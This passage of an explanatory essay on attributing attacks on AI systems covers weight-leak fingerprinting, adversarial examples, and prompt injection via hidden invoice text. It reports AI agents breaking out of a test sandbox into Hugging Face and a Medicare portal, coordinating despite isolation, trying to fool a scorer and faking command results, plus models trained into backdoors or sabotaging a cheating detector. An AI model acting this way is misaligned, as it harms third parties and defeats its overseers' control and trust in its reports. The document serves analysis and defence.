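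Later tests of the method gave mixed results. On a benchmark of models with known origins, Zhang and Goldstein found that it identified 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, studied more than 110 pairs and found that the method's scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for models of different sizes from the same series. But the method did give high scores to models built from a shared base, the relationship HonestAGI alleged. The score of 0.927 is therefore serious evidence of shared weights, though the error rate for a case like Pangu is unknown. Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times the amount of further training after which Zhu and colleagues' test still worked.

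The accusers are also hard to question. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that their analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained. Zhangxinyue describes the author as unnamed and claiming to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July. In *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models*, dworks reports that an anonymous writer claiming to belong to the Pangu team then alleged that another Huawei team had renamed Qwen and DeepSeek models. Nothing in the account verifies the writer's identity or the claim.

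Neither the correlation nor the denial settles where Pangu's weights came from. Huawei could provide much better evidence by releasing checkpoints from the start of training. If it trained Pangu from scratch, the earliest ones should look random and not resemble Qwen.

### The miqu leak

In early 2024, a model of unknown origin called miqu appeared on the internet forum 4chan. It performed so well that users suspected it came from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old Mistral model, VentureBeat reports. Mistral had trained the old model from Meta's Llama 2, according to The Decoder.

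Mensch's statement settled for miqu most of the questions that remain open about Pangu, including who owned the model, how it got out and what kind of person leaked it. Outsiders would have learned much less from testing the weights. Zhu and colleagues later compared miqu with Llama 2 70B and got a p-value too small to represent, even though Mistral had retrained and quantised the model. Two other models of the same size gave values above 0.5. The test correctly identified Llama 2 70B as miqu's ancestor, but Llama 2 belonged to Meta. Without Mistral's own file for comparison, an investigator could have concluded that someone had modified Llama 2 and never found out that the leaked model was Mistral's.

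Mensch didn't say that the watermark had exposed the employee, though it could have helped trace the leak if Mistral had given each customer a differently marked copy. The case is a confirmed leak of a company's weights, but it is weak evidence of how well companies protect their newest models, because Mistral described the model as old and had already shared it with selected customers.

### Models that give the wrong name

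When someone asks a chatbot for its name, it produces a likely continuation of the conversation, based on its training and any instructions from its operator. It has no record of who built it. New chatbots sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, and users may mistake this for an admission of theft.

People have posted huge numbers of chatbot answers on forums, blogs and code-sharing sites since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some include a sentence such as "I am ChatGPT, a language model trained by OpenAI", and crawlers collect them with the rest of the text. A new model's own name hardly appears in text from before its release, so when asked what it is, the model is more likely to give an established name. Developers usually correct this by fine-tuning on conversations that contain the right name. The model can still give the wrong name in a language they didn't cover, or when the operator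 hasn't supplied one.

Training on a rival's outputs can also make a model give the rival's name as its own if the developer forgets to remove that name from the data. A careful copier would find it with a text search, so the clue mainly helps identify careless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models trained on a rival's outputs sometimes give the rival's name, and so do 10% of other models. If the accuser initially saw a 10% chance that a model was trained on the rival's outputs, the wrong name would raise it only to about 18%, because other models make the mistake too.

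An accuser would learn more by asking the suspect model for something that never appeared on the public web, such as the answer to a secret prompt the owner had planted. The accuser should also ask several unrelated models the same question to check whether they can guess the answer, which is more likely if it is short.

### What a match leaves open

Even a perfect fingerprint wouldn't identify the thief. A security executive told Fortune that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos Preview. People who can use a model don't necessarily have access to its weights, but a developer's staff, cloud provider and business partners can still make a long list of suspects. A different mark in each partner's copy would narrow the list to one organisation. Investigators would then have to find out whether an employee leaked that copy or an intruder stole it.

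The date of the theft is also uncertain. An owner that keeps old checkpoints can compare the suspect model with each of them. If the closest match dates from 3 May, the theft can't have happened earlier, but the thief may have copied that checkpoint from an archive months later. Heavy retraining of the stolen model can also make it impossible to tell which of several neighbouring checkpoints it came from. The owner still learns roughly where to start searching its access logs, if it kept them.

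A match also doesn't show that the company now using the model knew where it came from. A start-up could download a stolen model that someone had renamed and published, then fine-tune it in good faith, and every test of descent could still link its model to the stolen one. To prove that the company knew, the owner would need messages, payment records or a witness. Signs that someone had disguised the weights would help, because an honest developer has little reason to shuffle a finished model's hidden units. But whoever passed the file on may have disguised them.

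## Evasive inputs and edge cases

After an evasion attack, the model still passes every test it passed before, because the crafted input leaves its weights unchanged. The only sign of the attack may be one wrong answer, and models give wrong answers to ordinary inputs every day.

### The definition and what falls outside it

Researchers call a crafted input an adversarial example. In the usual definition, the attacker starts from an input x that the model f gets right and looks for a change δ (delta) such that

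f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For an image, x is the list of its pixel values and f(x) is the model's answer. The change δ is a list of the amounts to add to those values. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on that size, usually set so low that people don't notice the difference. One common measure, L∞, is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can shift each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%. Another measure, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on L2 permits a large change to a few pixels. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known example in which faint noise makes a model label a school bus an ostrich.

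The definition compares two inputs, but an investigator often has only the one the model got wrong and can't calculate δ without the original input, x. The definition also doesn't require intent, so dust on a lens that shifted the pixels by the same amounts would satisfy it.

Many attacks don't involve a small change to an input. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested models on photographs of objects with clearly visible, misleading printed or handwritten words attached. They also searched for plain phrases, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day", that led an image generator to produce pictures a classifier would get wrong. The chosen phrases worked more than 84% of the time. The generated pictures have no unaltered original, so there is no perturbation δ to find. The same is true of a scam email written to avoid the words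 a spam filter has learned to flag.

### Ordinary photographs that fool classifiers

Unaltered photographs can cause the same errors. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 such photographs in a test set called ImageNet-A. They downloaded user-labelled photographs of 200 kinds of object from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then ran two versions of a popular classifier, ResNet-50, on ten crops of each. If either version got any crop right, or gave the correct answer more than 15% confidence, they deleted the photograph. They limited how often the same confusion could appear and picked clear pictures by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter and 80 made the final set.

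DenseNet-121, a classifier that was not used to select the pictures in ImageNet-A, scored about 2% on them. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard pictures of the same objects, and the researchers estimated that people would score about 90% on ImageNet-A. Nobody had tampered with the pictures, but classifiers mistook a swimming alligator for a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel.

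Newer models have largely closed this gap. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% for its largest model, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports a slightly lower score for its own. But the smallest Perception Encoder model scores 62.4%, so a camera or car that can only run a small model may still fail on many such pictures.

Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in the test set. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), one annotator checked a sample of ImageNet-A and judged 10% of the labels wrong, with a margin of error from 5% to 16%. If 10% holds for the whole set, a perfect model would score about 90%. Guo also looked at the standard ImageNet pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong and found that 61% were mislabeled. An investigator should therefore first check that the model really made a mistake.

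Protecting a model against crafted inputs can also make ordinary failures more common. Jia and colleagues found that versions of the CLIP image model hardened against small perturbations scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, worse than standard CLIP. Operators who harden a model this way should expect a larger share of its remaining errors to be ordinary failures. A wrong answer alone is no evidence of intent, because an ordinary photograph can cause one as easily as a crafted image can.

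### Why claims of reliable detection are suspect

A tool that reliably recognised crafted inputs would solve much of the problem, and researchers have proposed many detectors. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten of them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and found that many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt detectors of altered inputs. Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. The detector is robust at distance ε if it answers correctly on the original input x and, for every altered version within ε of x, either answers correctly or rejects. He proves that such a detector could be used to build a classifier that never rejects and answers correctly on every altered version within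 ε/2.

1. It runs the detector on the altered input. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier gives the detector's answer.
2. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input the detector accepts, and gives the answer for that one.

The search always succeeds, because the original x is within ε/2 of the altered input. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong answer, so the classifier must be right.

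This classifier is impractical because the search would take far too long. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers. A strong claim about detection therefore implies a strong claim about classification, which other researchers can check against known results. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% implied a classifier with the same accuracy against changes half as large, when the best known classifier reached 30%.

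Weak testing is the more likely explanation for these claims, though a detector's designers could have made a breakthrough without noticing. Most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to fool the detector, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors. The theorem also requires a measure of distance between inputs, and the usual way of measuring a sticker or patch, by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't qualify.

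Work since 2025 has not removed the doubt. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-tested an earlier detector and found that its outstanding accuracy came from tuning one setting. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, but its robust accuracy was only 21 to 23% when the attacker knew how it worked. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) was trained on one type of attack and recognised four others well, but those attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector.

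Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second model as a detector, using attacks designed to fool both it and the classifier. The detector wrongly rejects about 5% of clean images. Between 51% and 58% of L∞ attacks get past it, compared with 97% to 100% for four simpler detectors. About 95% of L2 attacks also get past it on two of the three image sets.

On one of those sets, the detector raises an alarm for about 43% of L∞ attacks and 5.5% of clean images. An alarm is about eight times as common under attack, as with the suspicious loss curve in the earlier example, so if attacks are rare, most alarms will still be false. For L2 attacks, the alarm rate is 4.4%, slightly lower than for clean images, so an alarm is not useful evidence of one. The 5.5% rate also comes from typical clean images, whereas an investigator has to distinguish an attack from an edge case.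 A difficult clean image probably sets off the detector more often than a typical one, which would make an alarm even weaker evidence of an attack.

### Stickers on the road

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how security researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane by placing a few stickers on the road. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, identifies lanes from road markings. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the researchers first found that it handled broken or hidden lines well, presumably because Tesla had trained it on many of them. This robustness reportedly made the system more likely to treat a few marks as a lane, and three inconspicuous stickers were enough to mislead it.

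Tesla replied that the researchers had altered the car's surroundings and that the driver must step in when Autopilot errs, according to The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*. In FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, experts said the test fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. These objections concern how much the test reveals about the car's security, and they don't help identify who placed a sticker.

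The laboratory also broke into the Autopilot system of a Model S and steered the car with a wireless gamepad. That attack requires running code on the car, which may leave the usual indicators of compromise. The only trace stickers leave on the car's computer is a record of what its cameras saw. If a Tesla swerved in the same way on a public road and nobody claimed responsibility, the cause could be worn markings, a prank or an attack.

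| Evidence | Worn markings | Prank | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material on the road | Old paint or tar that matches maintenance records | Recent stickers, tape or paint | Recent stickers, tape or paint |
| Position | Follows an old lane line or a repair | Easy to reach, perhaps easy to notice | Hard to notice, where a small swerve leads into traffic |
| Other cars | Errors become more common over months | Errors begin on one date | Errors begin on one date, perhaps just before a particular car passes |
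| Preparation | None | Little testing; perhaps messages between friends | Trials on the same car model and software version |
| Afterwards | The marks stay | Someone posts a video | Someone removes the marks or profits from the crash |

The investigator should begin by replaying the car's camera images with the marks digitally removed. If the software then keeps to its lane, the marks caused the swerve. Their material and age can usually show whether they are wear or were placed deliberately, though scraps of tape left by a road crew could look suspicious. To tell a prank from an attack, the investigator needs evidence of purpose, such as messages, purchases or footage of the person at work. Trials on the same model of car suggest serious preparation, but security researchers, including Tencent's, have run them too.

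### Hidden instructions or the agent's own error

Attackers can also mislead an AI agent with ordinary text in a document. A language model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the document as an instruction. Smith and Ingram cite a 2025 report of a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant, which could leak data through the documents it consulted. Such a flaw makes an attack possible but doesn't prove that an attack caused any particular leak.

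An agent processing invoices might email a customer list to an outside address because one of the invoices contained an instruction to do so in white text on a white background. It might also do this because it confused two recipients or misapplied a legitimate instruction such as "send all records to our accountant".

When an agent leaks a list to an outside address after reading an invoice, an investigator would start with the text the agent received, since a person looking at the page would miss a line written in white letters. If the address is long and unusual and appears only in that invoice, the agent almost certainly got it there. The investigator would then rerun the task many times with and without the suspect line, because agents don't behave identically every time. If the agent leaks the list in 15 of 20 runs with the line and in none of 20 without it, the line is very probably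 the cause. If it leaks the list about equally often either way, the agent's own error is the better explanation.

The comparison requires the same model version, documents and tools, any of which the operator may have updated since the leak. It also can't rule out a trigger planted in training, because removing a line that contained the trigger would stop the leak too.

Even if a line caused the leak, its author may have meant no harm. A security course might quote a malicious instruction as an example, and an agent summarising the course might obey it. Hiding the line is better evidence of intent, because few honest authors would hide a command to send away customer records. But the supplier named on the invoice may not have written the hidden line, since someone could have hacked its account or altered the template it uses.

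### Evidence that can reveal an attack

Replaying the Tesla's images and rerunning the invoice task both depend on retained inputs. A stored input is more useful if the investigator can also find the original, for instance when someone has altered a published photograph. Subtracting the original from the stored picture gives the change, δ. The investigator can then apply thousands of random changes of the same size to the original, along with ordinary compression and resizing. If almost none of them changes the model's answer, δ is unlikely to be an accident. However, operators often have cost and privacy reasons to delete inputs, and a system that compresses pictures before storing them may erase δ.

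An attacker who can't see inside a model may have to experiment on it. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who repeatedly modify a query and watch the output until the model errs. Each query looks normal, but the sequence may not. If an account sends 3,000 slightly different versions of one picture and the last causes the failure, deliberate search is a strong explanation. A security camera also sends thousands of near-identical pictures, but they change with the scene, whereas an attacker's changes depend on the model's previous answers. A developer testing a product for weaknesses could produce the same sequence, so the investigator also needs to know who ran the account and why.

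A clean query history doesn't rule out an attack. The attacker can spread queries over many accounts, as people who distill models do, or practise on another copy of the system, for example by buying the same car. Practising on a different model is less reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which most small perturbations made for one model fooled only models of the same family. However, the unaltered photographs they collected themselves fooled every model family they tested.

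An investigator can also ask who gained from the error. Attackers can often choose which wrong answer a model gives, and in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests at least 96% of such attempts against the classifier succeeded. An error that benefits someone is therefore more suspicious than one that benefits nobody, but accidental errors can benefit people too. If an insurer's model overestimates the damage in 1% of honest photographs, 1,000 of every 100,000 honest claimants will profit by chance.

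Repeated gains are stronger evidence of an attack. At that rate, a claimant who files three claims would benefit from independent errors in all three about once in a million times. The errors may not be independent, though, because the same car photographed in the same badly lit garage could mislead the model every time. Some attacks have no obvious beneficiary. A prankster who makes a car swerve gains no money, and an attack meant to damage a carmaker's reputation would benefit all its competitors.

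## Failures mistaken for attacks

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and see an attack where no person intended any harm. AI agents make this mistake easier to make, because an agent that goes beyond its task can break into a computer using the same techniques as a human intruder. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July but took another week to learn who ran them.

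### The Hugging Face timeline

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages.

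| Date in 2026 | Event | Knowledge of the source |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Neither company connects the intrusion to OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | An AI agent system, with model and operator unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected its data | Unchanged |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity in ExploitGym | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face |
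| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI's agents are the likely source |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | Detailed accounts of what the agents did and why |

By 16 July Hugging Face already knew a lot about how the attack worked. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events and an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. It also refers to an "attacker" whose model the company couldn't identify. The model might have been a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. In both cases the company assumed that a hostile person was behind the agents, and it reported the breach to law enforcement. The assumption was reasonable,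 because the intruder had run code without permission, stolen credentials and spread through several clusters. In a conventional break-in, such evidence is usually enough to show whether someone acted deliberately.

The source of the breach came to light because OpenAI was investigating a separate problem on its own network. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in an account on another company's storage platform, where the agents had been leaving files. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the breach. It had also found the same storage account in its own investigation, along with the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned through this exchange that it was responsible.

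None of these matches would have been conclusive alone. Many people can obtain the same stolen credentials, and an intruder might have been using OpenAI's server as a relay, which would also explain the hostname. Together, the matches made a coincidence very unlikely, and OpenAI could check them against its records of what its agents had done. Hugging Face had no access to those records. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, but without OpenAI's cooperation it would have had a strong lead and no way to tell a runaway test from a hacked server or a hostile employee. The attribution depended on the responsible company coming forward, and a company with more to lose might not have done so.

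METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Redwood Research. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

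OpenAI supplied those transcripts, chose the dates they covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the recorded result of at least one command, though METR found only small-scale tests of the technique. METR's report is therefore a partly independent reading of OpenAI's records, and outsiders can't use it to check whether those records are accurate.

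### The Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, but the Australian government did not learn of a second incident for 84 days. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September, at least ten days later.

Australia's signals intelligence agency published a notice about the Hugging Face breach on 24 July (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). OpenAI had not yet found the Medicare access, so it could not have warned the agency that Australia was affected too.

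If a government had found the access in early July, it could have had twelve weeks in which to blame, and perhaps punish, the wrong party. Australia had imposed sanctions on a Russian man in 2024 over the theft of customer data from Medibank, a private health insurer. Investigators might have suspected another criminal group, or a foreign intelligence service collecting health records. It is unclear whether they would have considered an American company's test before OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face breach on 21 July.

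### Who did it and whether anyone meant to

Investigators can ask a human intruder about motive, but they can know exactly which AI agent broke into a system and still not know whether any person wanted it to. In the Hugging Face case, it is clear who did it, at least down to the company and the models. The question of intent has four parts: what the agents were trying to achieve, what their operator had told them to do, whether the company took enough care, and what training had taught the models.

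The agents do not seem to have been trying to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for solutions to the test. METR reached a somewhat different conclusion after using AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, the program that would grade them. Around 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and roughly 30 to find solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

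The agents could already calculate the flags without exploiting anything. The paper that introduced ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. An investigator who asked who would profit from the stolen private code and cloud credentials would have considered extortionists, rivals and spies, but not a mistaken belief about how a test was marked.

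The intrusion had a harmless aim, but it wasn't an accident like a chip failure. The agents planned it over several days, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one other agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Courts and governments have so far looked for this kind of knowledge and planning in people, but here they would find it only in the software agents' transcripts.

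OpenAI's instructions to the agents are evidence against a deliberate attack by the company. METR found that OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that any other approach would fail. But OpenAI had asked the models to attack software and had switched off safeguards that would normally limit this. Instructions are useful evidence because they are written down before the event. If a government had told its agents to collect Hugging Face's private data and later blamed a runaway test, the original instructions would show that its account was false. But the government would hold those instructions and could withhold or rewrite them. An outsider may also have supplied the instruction that caused the attack, such as by hiding it in a document the agent read.

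The evidence against OpenAI is stronger for negligence, which requires a failure to take reasonable care but no intent to harm. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. A victim could argue that this was negligence in law, but a court would have to decide.

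### Training as a suspect

The cause may also lie in training, months before the incident. OpenAI's report describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the environment that held the original and copied it. The grading software rewarded the result, which made the model more likely to do something similar. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the main model involved in the breach.

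The test then gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The models were persistent, had been rewarded for shortcuts before, and faced tasks they could not solve, which is enough to explain what happened without anyone having planned any part of it.

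A saboteur could produce the same history, though. Someone who wanted a model to break out of its sandbox could leave exploitable flaws in a few training tasks, and training would then reward the model for exploiting them. The flaws would look like ones that engineers leave by mistake. There is no sign that this happened at OpenAI, but METR's investigation didn't cover training. The Decoder reports that shortly before that investigation began, METR had called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Without that access, outsiders have to rely on the company to rule out tampering.

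Flawed training data can change a model's behavior on subjects the data doesn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a wider set of questions the rate was about 6%, and an open model from Alibaba's Qwen series showed a weaker effect.

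An investigator who saw only the model's answers about enslaving humans could easily suspect that someone had poisoned it with hostile text. A search of the training data for such text would find nothing, because none of the examples mentioned enslaving humans. The real cause could be a batch of bad code that a contractor carelessly supplied.

The researchers also trained a model on data in which the insecure code appeared only when the request contained a trigger. With the trigger, the model gave bad answers to about half of the selected questions, and without it to fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers planted this backdoor deliberately, but an honest dataset might produce something similar if most of its insecure code came from one source with a distinctive file header.

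These results don't make an innocent cause likely in every case. All 6,000 examples contained flawed code, whereas an ordinary dataset mixes good code with bad. The apparent purpose of the code also mattered. When the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, training on the same answers produced almost no hostile behaviour. An investigator therefore has to read the requests as well as the code, and ask how a batch made up entirely of flawed examples entered the data.

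A later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), is closer to what OpenAI described. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of trials. Nobody had trained it to sabotage research, but an engineer who found the weakened code might have suspected a colleague of sabotage.

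### Two company explanations

When a model behaves strangely, outsiders usually learn the cause from the company that runs it. Two such explanations from 2025 show how much outsiders can check.

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately serving a weaker model to save computing power. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic blamed three overlapping bugs and said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, then, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour. Another made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a compiler, which translates a program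 for a particular chip, and sometimes excluded the most probable next word from the model's choices.

Users could check parts of this account. Anyone who had saved an English answer with stray Thai characters could compare its date with the period Anthropic gave. An engineer who rented the same type of chip could test whether the compiler failed as described. The misdirected requests are harder to confirm, because only Anthropic has the routing records. If 0.8% of requests were misdirected, a tester who sent 100 separate requests would have had a 45% chance of having none misdirected.

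The denial of intent is harder still to verify, since a list of bugs can't prove that a company didn't also lower quality on purpose to save money. An outsider could look for a pattern that cost-cutting would produce and these bugs would not. If someone had sent Claude the same questions every hour for several months, a drop in quality at busy times of day would have supported the users' suspicion, while a drop that began with a software change and ended when the change was reversed would have supported Anthropic. This testing has to begin before the complaints do. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed much of the problem, and its privacy rules limited how far engineers could examine the conversations users complained about.

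xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave the opposite kind of explanation. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each request, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, the change had bypassed the company's review process. The statement blamed a deliberate act but named no one and gave no motive.

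The public replies support part of this. They are timestamped, so anyone could see that the behaviour started suddenly, concerned one subject and stopped soon afterwards. A changed prompt explains that pattern much better than poisoned training data, which would have required xAI to train and release a new version of the model. Some users also got Grok to describe its instructions, but a chatbot can invent such a description, so it is weak evidence unless the same unusual wording appears in unrelated conversations.

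xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on. This lets outsiders follow later changes, but they can't confirm that the published text is the one Grok receives, and it doesn't reveal who edited the prompt on 14 May. Whether the change was unauthorised is the hardest part to check. An employee acting alone and an employee following a manager's spoken request would leave the same edit in the company's records. To tell them apart, an outside investigator would need the access logs, the messages around the time of the edit and the chance to question the person who made it.

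## Deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

Governments try to prevent attacks partly by threatening to punish whoever carries them out, which is called deterrence by punishment. An attacker who expects the victim to blame a faulty chip, or to see an ordinary customer, has little reason to fear such a threat. The argument that punishment works poorly for attacks on AI systems runs as follows:

1. A threat of punishment deters an attacker only if the attacker expects the punishment to follow.
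2. The attacker expects it only if the victim is likely to detect the attack, identify the attacker and respond.
3. Attacks on AI systems lower each of these chances.
4. Threats of punishment therefore deter attacks on AI systems less than they deter other attacks.

### The price of a low chance of punishment

A threat deters an attack when

q × R > G

Here q is the attacker's estimate of the chance of punishment, R is the attacker's loss if punished, and G is the attacker's gain. Suppose a laboratory could save $20 million by copying a rival's model. A fine of $21 million would deter it if the fine were certain. If only one copier in ten were fined, the fine would have to exceed $200 million.

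The chance q is itself a product of several chances. Say that the victim has a 50% chance of noticing that something is wrong. If it notices, it has a 50% chance of concluding that someone caused the harm deliberately, then a 60% chance of identifying the right culprit, and finally a 50% chance of responding. These numbers are only illustrative, but they give

q = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.075

The attacker escapes punishment more than nine times in ten, even though none of the steps looks hopeless. To deter the attack, the punishment must therefore cost over 13 times the gain, or about $267 million for the laboratory that saves $20 million. If the victim raised the chance of success at each of the four steps to 90%, the punishment would have to cost only about 1.5 times the gain.

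### Where the premises hold

Deterrence depends on the attacker's beliefs, so a government can sometimes deter attacks by seeming to have a capability it lacks. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues note in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (2017) that countries have an incentive to overstate how well they can trace attacks. Some attackers, such as an insider acting on a grudge, don't weigh the consequences. No person planned the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, so there was nobody for a threat of retaliation to deter, though the prospect of paying damages might have made OpenAI more careful.

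The second premise leaves out two complications. A victim may know who attacked and still do nothing. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, and Syria did not immediately acknowledge the destruction, let alone blame Israel. A victim may also punish a suspect who did nothing, which weakens the threat too. Strictly, q is how much attacking raises the chance of punishment. If a state has a 7.5% chance of punishment when it attacks and a 3% chance when it doesn't, attacking adds only 4.5 percentage points. To deter the attack, the punishment would then have to be 22 times as large as the gain.

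The third premise holds better for some attacks than for others. The chances in the table below are again invented, but their order follows from the evidence each kind of attack leaves.

| Attack | Noticed | Judged deliberate | Correctly attributed | Answered | q | Punishment must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage that makes a model slightly worse | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.008 | 125 times the gain |
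| A large extraction campaign | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 10 times the gain |
| Theft of weights that later appear online | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 6 times the gain |

If sabotage makes a model only slightly weaker, the result looks like an ordinary disappointment, and the developer may never investigate. Extraction leaves account records, which Anthropic and OpenAI have used to link campaigns to particular laboratories. Responding is harder, because the laboratories are abroad and a provider can do little more than ban their accounts. The argument against punishment is therefore much stronger for quiet sabotage than for large-scale extraction.

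A heavy penalty can make up for a small q only if the victim is willing to impose it. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* says in its abstract that deterrence requires timely, clear and proportionate retaliation. It also points out that knowing who attacked doesn't settle how culpable they are. Cyberattacks cause harm indirectly, and one operation can serve several purposes. Someone who poisons a web page to mislead one company's chatbot may damage ten other models whose developers collected the same page. A penalty of 125 times the attacker's gain would be hard to defend as proportionate, unless the victim's loss was also far larger than that gain.

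### The risk of punishing an innocent party

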